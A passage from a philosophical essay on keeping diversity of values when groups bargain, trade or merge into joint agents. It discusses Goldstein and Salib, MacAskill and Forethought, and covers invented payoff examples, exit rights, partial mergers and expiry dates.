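Goldstein and Salib give an example in which a well-meaning group tries to seize control. If the group has a 20% chance of producing a future half as good as the best possible one, it achieves 10% of the best possible value on average. A liberal society certain to achieve 15% would be the better choice, even with no chance of reaching 50%. MacAskill also wants to keep options open. His goal is "viatopia", a society that can guide itself towards a very good future without yet knowing what that future would be, and he thinks many moral views would probably flourish there.

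Not every value is worth preserving. If a group wants to keep slaves, its survival adds to the number of value systems but makes the world worse. Bailey and Nguyen exclude Nazis from the diversity they praise. A society can let people hold and discuss a cruel view while forbidding them to act on it, which preserves most of what others could learn from arguing with them. Deciding what counts as cruel is hard, because a majority with the power to suppress slaveholders could also have suppressed abolitionists. A rule against harming people who haven't consented would be safer than a rule against views most people find repugnant, but people would still disagree about whom the rule should protect, as Victoria and Paul do about animals.

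### Agreement by argument or by pressure

Diversity of values can also disappear because people learn something. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) ask to what extent future decision-makers will reach moral views that are widely shared, accurate and strong enough to act on. If everyone came to oppose slavery for good reasons, values would be less diverse, but nobody should want that disagreement back.

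When people give up a view because a neighbour threatens them, their agreement is no evidence that the neighbour is right. The same is true if they accept payment to act differently. Paul is vegetarian because Victoria pays him, so his diet is no evidence that animals matter. He would eat meat again if the payments stopped, whereas someone persuaded by argument would not. Once he has merged with Victoria, we can no longer check whether he would go back, because he no longer exists separately from her.

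Free discussion doesn't guarantee good arguments either. Goldstein and Salib compare a moral visionary who retreats to the desert, where nobody can change his mind, with an evangelist who talks to everyone and risks changing his own. The evangelist's views will spread further, which is progress if discussion favours the truth. But Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that some ideas may spread because they are catchy. A few people who still disagree can help others tell true ideas from catchy ones, and others give up little to keep these dissenters around if they need few resources.

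### Why bargainers may lose what they all want

People could value diversity and still bargain it away, because those who make a deal bear only a small part of the loss. Suppose 1,000 groups pair up, and each pair considers merging. Each merger would save each partner 10 units in bargaining costs, but it would also leave the world with one fewer independent critic and source of ideas, a loss of 0.05 units for every group.

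Any two partners gain 20 units between them from merging and lose 0.1, so they merge. The other 998 groups together lose 49.9 units. If all 500 pairs merge, each group gains 10 units and loses 25, ending up 15 units worse off. The numbers are invented, but the same thing could happen whenever the benefits of independence are spread widely enough.

Variety of outcomes has the same problem. MacAskill imagines many future beings who each try to make their own life as good as possible and all settle on the same kind of life. They might all prefer a more varied world, but none would want to be the one who gave up the best life to create it. He suggests that variety may therefore be a moral public good, like consensium.

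Later generations would bear much of the loss, and they can't take part in the deal. Longer lives would help a little. Goldstein and Salib note that someone who expects to live for thousands of years has a selfish reason to care about the distant future. But she would rather invest in things she can keep for herself, so the unborn would benefit mainly from investments she couldn't stop others from sharing, such as new technology. A merger could also change what later generations want, because people who grew up with only the blended values might never miss the originals.

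#### Buying diversity

One reply is that people who value diversity can pay for it. Goldstein and Salib treat harm to outsiders as a failure to bargain, and expect AI to make such failures rarer. In the example, a pair of groups would stay separate in exchange for slightly more than 19.9 units. The other 998 groups could raise this by paying about 0.02 units each, less than half of what each would lose from the merger. If all the groups made such payments to each other, the payments would roughly cancel out, so the groups could just promise not to merge.

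Each pair would still do best by merging while the others kept their promise not to, so someone would have to enforce the agreement. Compensating groups for not merging also encourages threats, as it did with the temple bells, because two groups could announce a merger just to get offers to call it off.

The price is also wrong because later generations can't take part in the trade. If each living group lost only 0.01 units from the merger, the 998 outsiders would together pay at most 9.98 to prevent it. That isn't enough, so they would let it happen even if later generations stood to lose a hundred times as much. A government could borrow the money and leave later taxpayers to repay it, but people alive today would still have to guess what their descendants would want to keep.

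Parties to a merger can secure a variety of outcomes more easily than they can secure independence. They could add a term to the merged utility function, like the formula for nine types, that rewards different kinds of lives. The new agent would then create those lives without further compensation, but only in the varieties the term described. Independence can't be secured this way, because the merged agent would have to give up control of some resources to preserve critics who could overrule it, and the merger would then be only partial.

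### How much each kind of deal preserves

| | Insurance | Error correction | Variety of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | Each view keeps its own resources, but may lose them through bad deals | Each party can try its own way and change course | Likely if the parties want different things |
| Standing compromise | Each view keeps a party to defend it, but one bad policy can hurt them all | The parties can renegotiate, but have fewer separate results to compare | Depends on the shared policy |
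| Irreversible merger | Each view keeps a weight, which may bring it no resources | The agent can correct its factual beliefs, but nobody outside can correct its goal | As much as the goal rewards |

Merging is sometimes safer than trade. A weak group that expects to lose a little in every deal, or to lose a war, might do better with a guaranteed share inside a merged agent. And if all the traders want the same thing, a merged agent whose goal rewards variety will create a more varied world than they would. But errors are much harder to correct after a merger, because a mistake in the joint goal affects everything the agent controls and nobody else has the resources to fix it.

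### Keeping a way out

A party could agree to pool its resources on condition that it can withdraw them later. This *exit right* is useful only if someone who still holds the party's original values decides when to use it. The ecologists could keep a small council outside the custodian, with its own advisers and the power to reclaim their land. The council would need protection from the custodian, which would have a reason to influence it. The welfarists would also want limits on the council's power, since the ecologists could threaten to leave whenever they wanted better terms. The ecologists would gain less from such threats if their exit share were fixed and they had to give long notice.

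The parties could also merge only part of what they own. Suppose they have 100 units of resources, and pooling makes resources 30% more productive. A full merger gives them 130 units. If they pool 80 and keep 20 apart, they get 124, but if the joint agent turns out to have the wrong values, they still have 20 units instead of none.

Another kind of partial merger combines some functions and leaves the rest separate. Forethought gives the example of the European Union, whose members gradually merged their trade policy and competition rules, and in many cases their currencies, while remaining separate states. One aim was to make them depend on each other so much that war became hard to imagine. The same dependence makes leaving harder, so each function that members merge weakens their right to exit a little. Parties worried about losing their values could start by merging functions they hardly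 disagree about, such as tracking asteroids, and keep separate control of education and of how they train their AIs.

Expiry dates let people make a deal without binding their descendants forever. But Forethought warns that if both sides know when an agreement will end, they may race to be the stronger one by then, and the agreement may collapse early. The million-year limit on ordinary human life that *Stratified Utopia* considers would be worse, because the inhabitants would have nothing left when the time ran out. An expiry date protects a weak party only if the two sides also agree on what each keeps when the deal ends. If the whole planet goes to whoever is stronger that day, the expiry date only postpones the fight between the ecologists and the welfarists. If each side gets its own half back, they can renew the deal, change it or go their separate ways.
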